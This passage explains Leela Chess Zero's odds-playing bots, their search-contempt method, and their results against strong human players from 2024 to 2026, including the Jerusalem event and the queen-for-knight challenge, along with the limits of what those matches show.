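Joshi thinks such mistakes are useful in self-play because they show where further training could correct a network. In a 100-game match of ordinary chess, search-contempt with an N_scl of 5 won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17 against ordinary search. The opponent chose its moves with enough randomness to produce an equally high share of decisive games in self-play. Nobody has reported training a full network this way, so it isn't known whether the stronger games would make training faster.

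The developers later split the odds bots' nodes between two kinds of search. One searches the opponent's replies normally, to catch most blunders, and the other still samples from the frozen counts. Mcgowan wrote in December 2025 that the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops setting traps. One idea for improving it came from Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo. An engine that imitates people would run its own small search at each of the opponent's positions, without access to what Leela's search had already found.

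### Results against people from 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, before search-contempt, Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster with a FIDE rating of 2473, played eight knight-odds games against the Leela bot at 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman reported that Benjamin won two, lost one and drew five. The next day Fabiano Caruana, then second in the FIDE rankings, played the same bot at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move and lost 8.5 to 0.5.

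Caruana is a much stronger player than Benjamin, and Leela moved within a second or two in Benjamin's games. The human's thinking time is the obvious explanation for the reversal, since an extra piece helps only a player with enough time to avoid the traps. This explanation also fits the bots' early results, which were best in bullet and worst in rapid.

Benjamin's match was too short to show whether raising Leela's search limit helped. He won the first two games, and after the first day the developers raised the limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes per move. Leela then won one game and drew four. Kaufman wrote that this "could be just a coincidence", but added that the bot had since played about 500 other games without a real loss. A longer search may suit a slow game, in which the opponent makes fewer mistakes.

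Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's top players, tried three of the handicaps. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura drew a bullet match at queen odds and lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2. At rook odds, he lost by 9.5 to 4.5, although he had White in 8 of the 14 games. Kaufman took the last two scores as evidence that a rook is not a much larger handicap than a knight. The bot did move to a faster graphics card between those two matches, but Kaufman thought this had helped only slightly.

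### The Jerusalem event

Most of the online games were fast and had nothing at stake. The event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a stricter test. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 38 games between 19 players and the bots, 31 of them at rook odds. The players competed in person at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and could win prize money. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once on one graphics card.

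| Rook-odds games | Leela's wins | Draws | Losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| 17 against titled players | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |

A performance rating combines the score with the opponents' average rating, which was 2166 across all 31 games. With so few games, the margin of error puts Leela's performance rating between about 2220 and 2460. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. If these players were stronger than their ratings, Leela's performance rating is too low.

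Leela performed better against the stronger players. The developers attribute this to the search's assumption that the opponent is strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap. If the opening goes badly, the search therefore rates a draw by repetition as a good result. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose. Leela would have done better against the weaker players if its settings had assumed a lower rating for them.

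The developers also compared the event with 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. Leela moved at about the same speed in both, so the gap of almost 600 points comes mostly from the extra time the players in Jerusalem had. The developers estimate that the usual gap in quality between human blitz and slow chess is about 500 points. The remaining 100 points may reflect the handicap, but they could also come from differences between the two groups of players or from changes to the search during the year.

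Every player who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by the engine Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Winning with an extra rook evidently took very precise play. From these games and the earlier ones, the developers estimate that Leela would be evenly matched in slow chess against a player with a FIDE rating of about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

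### The queen-for-knight challenge of 2026

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela Chess Zero at queen-for-knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at 3 minutes per game. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, and more than 400 more games were played.

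Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in FIDE blitz, won the prize, with a total score of 20 to 14. The next best was Felix Xie, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), who scored 25 to 32. Leela's performance corresponded to a FIDE blitz rating of about 2580 at the slower speed and more than 100 points higher at the faster speeds. The difference of one second per move may have caused most of that gap, but the players had also gained experience by the time they played the slower games.

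Xiong had a losing record on the first day and said that many earlier bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped. People can learn a program's habits, so its performance rating may fall over time even if the program doesn't change.

The bot had no network of its own for this handicap, so it used one trained at rook odds. A second challenge opened on 21 March at two-knight odds, using a bot with a network trained for that handicap. Kaufman considered this handicap slightly larger, yet the bot's earlier results with it were almost as good, which he attributed to the dedicated network.

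### What the matches can't separate

Each of these results reflects the network, the search settings, the hardware, the opponent and the time control together:

| Opponent | Handicap | Time per player | Network and search | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Ordinary network, contempt | 30% |
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Odds network | 83% |
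| Liang, 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Odds network | 68% |
| Benjamin, 2025 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Odds network | 44% |
| Caruana, 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Odds network, higher node limit | 94% |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Odds network, search-contempt | 68% |
| Jerusalem, 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Odds network, later search-contempt | 71% |
| Xiong, 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | Rook-odds network, search-contempt | 41% |

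No two rows differ in only one respect. Hardware is probably the least important factor in the matches with a fixed node limit, because a faster card mainly makes Leela move sooner. It could have mattered more since late 2025, when the developers began letting the search use more nodes once a position is no longer lost. They attribute recent progress at rook odds to the search, since the network they used in Jerusalem was a year old.

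The effect of time pressure is harder to remove. Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, argued in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026) that blitz results prove little because people make careless mistakes at that speed. Kaufman agreed that ratings would be several hundred points lower at slower time controls, but said that few titled players would play long games for a small prize and that cheating would be harder to detect.

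Another participant argued that the program can't win or even draw at such odds unless the human makes a mistake. This is true, but it doesn't mean the bots have learned only to exploit human weaknesses. Kaufman points out that a player behind in material should avoid equal exchanges against any opponent, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. By this account, some of what the odds networks learned is ordinary chess skill for unusual positions. Kaufman expects them to do better than normal engines when giving odds to a traditional engine, though by a smaller margin than when giving odds to engines that imitate people. A direct test would have an odds network and an ordinary one each give a knight to a weakened version of Stockfish, with the same search and number of nodes.
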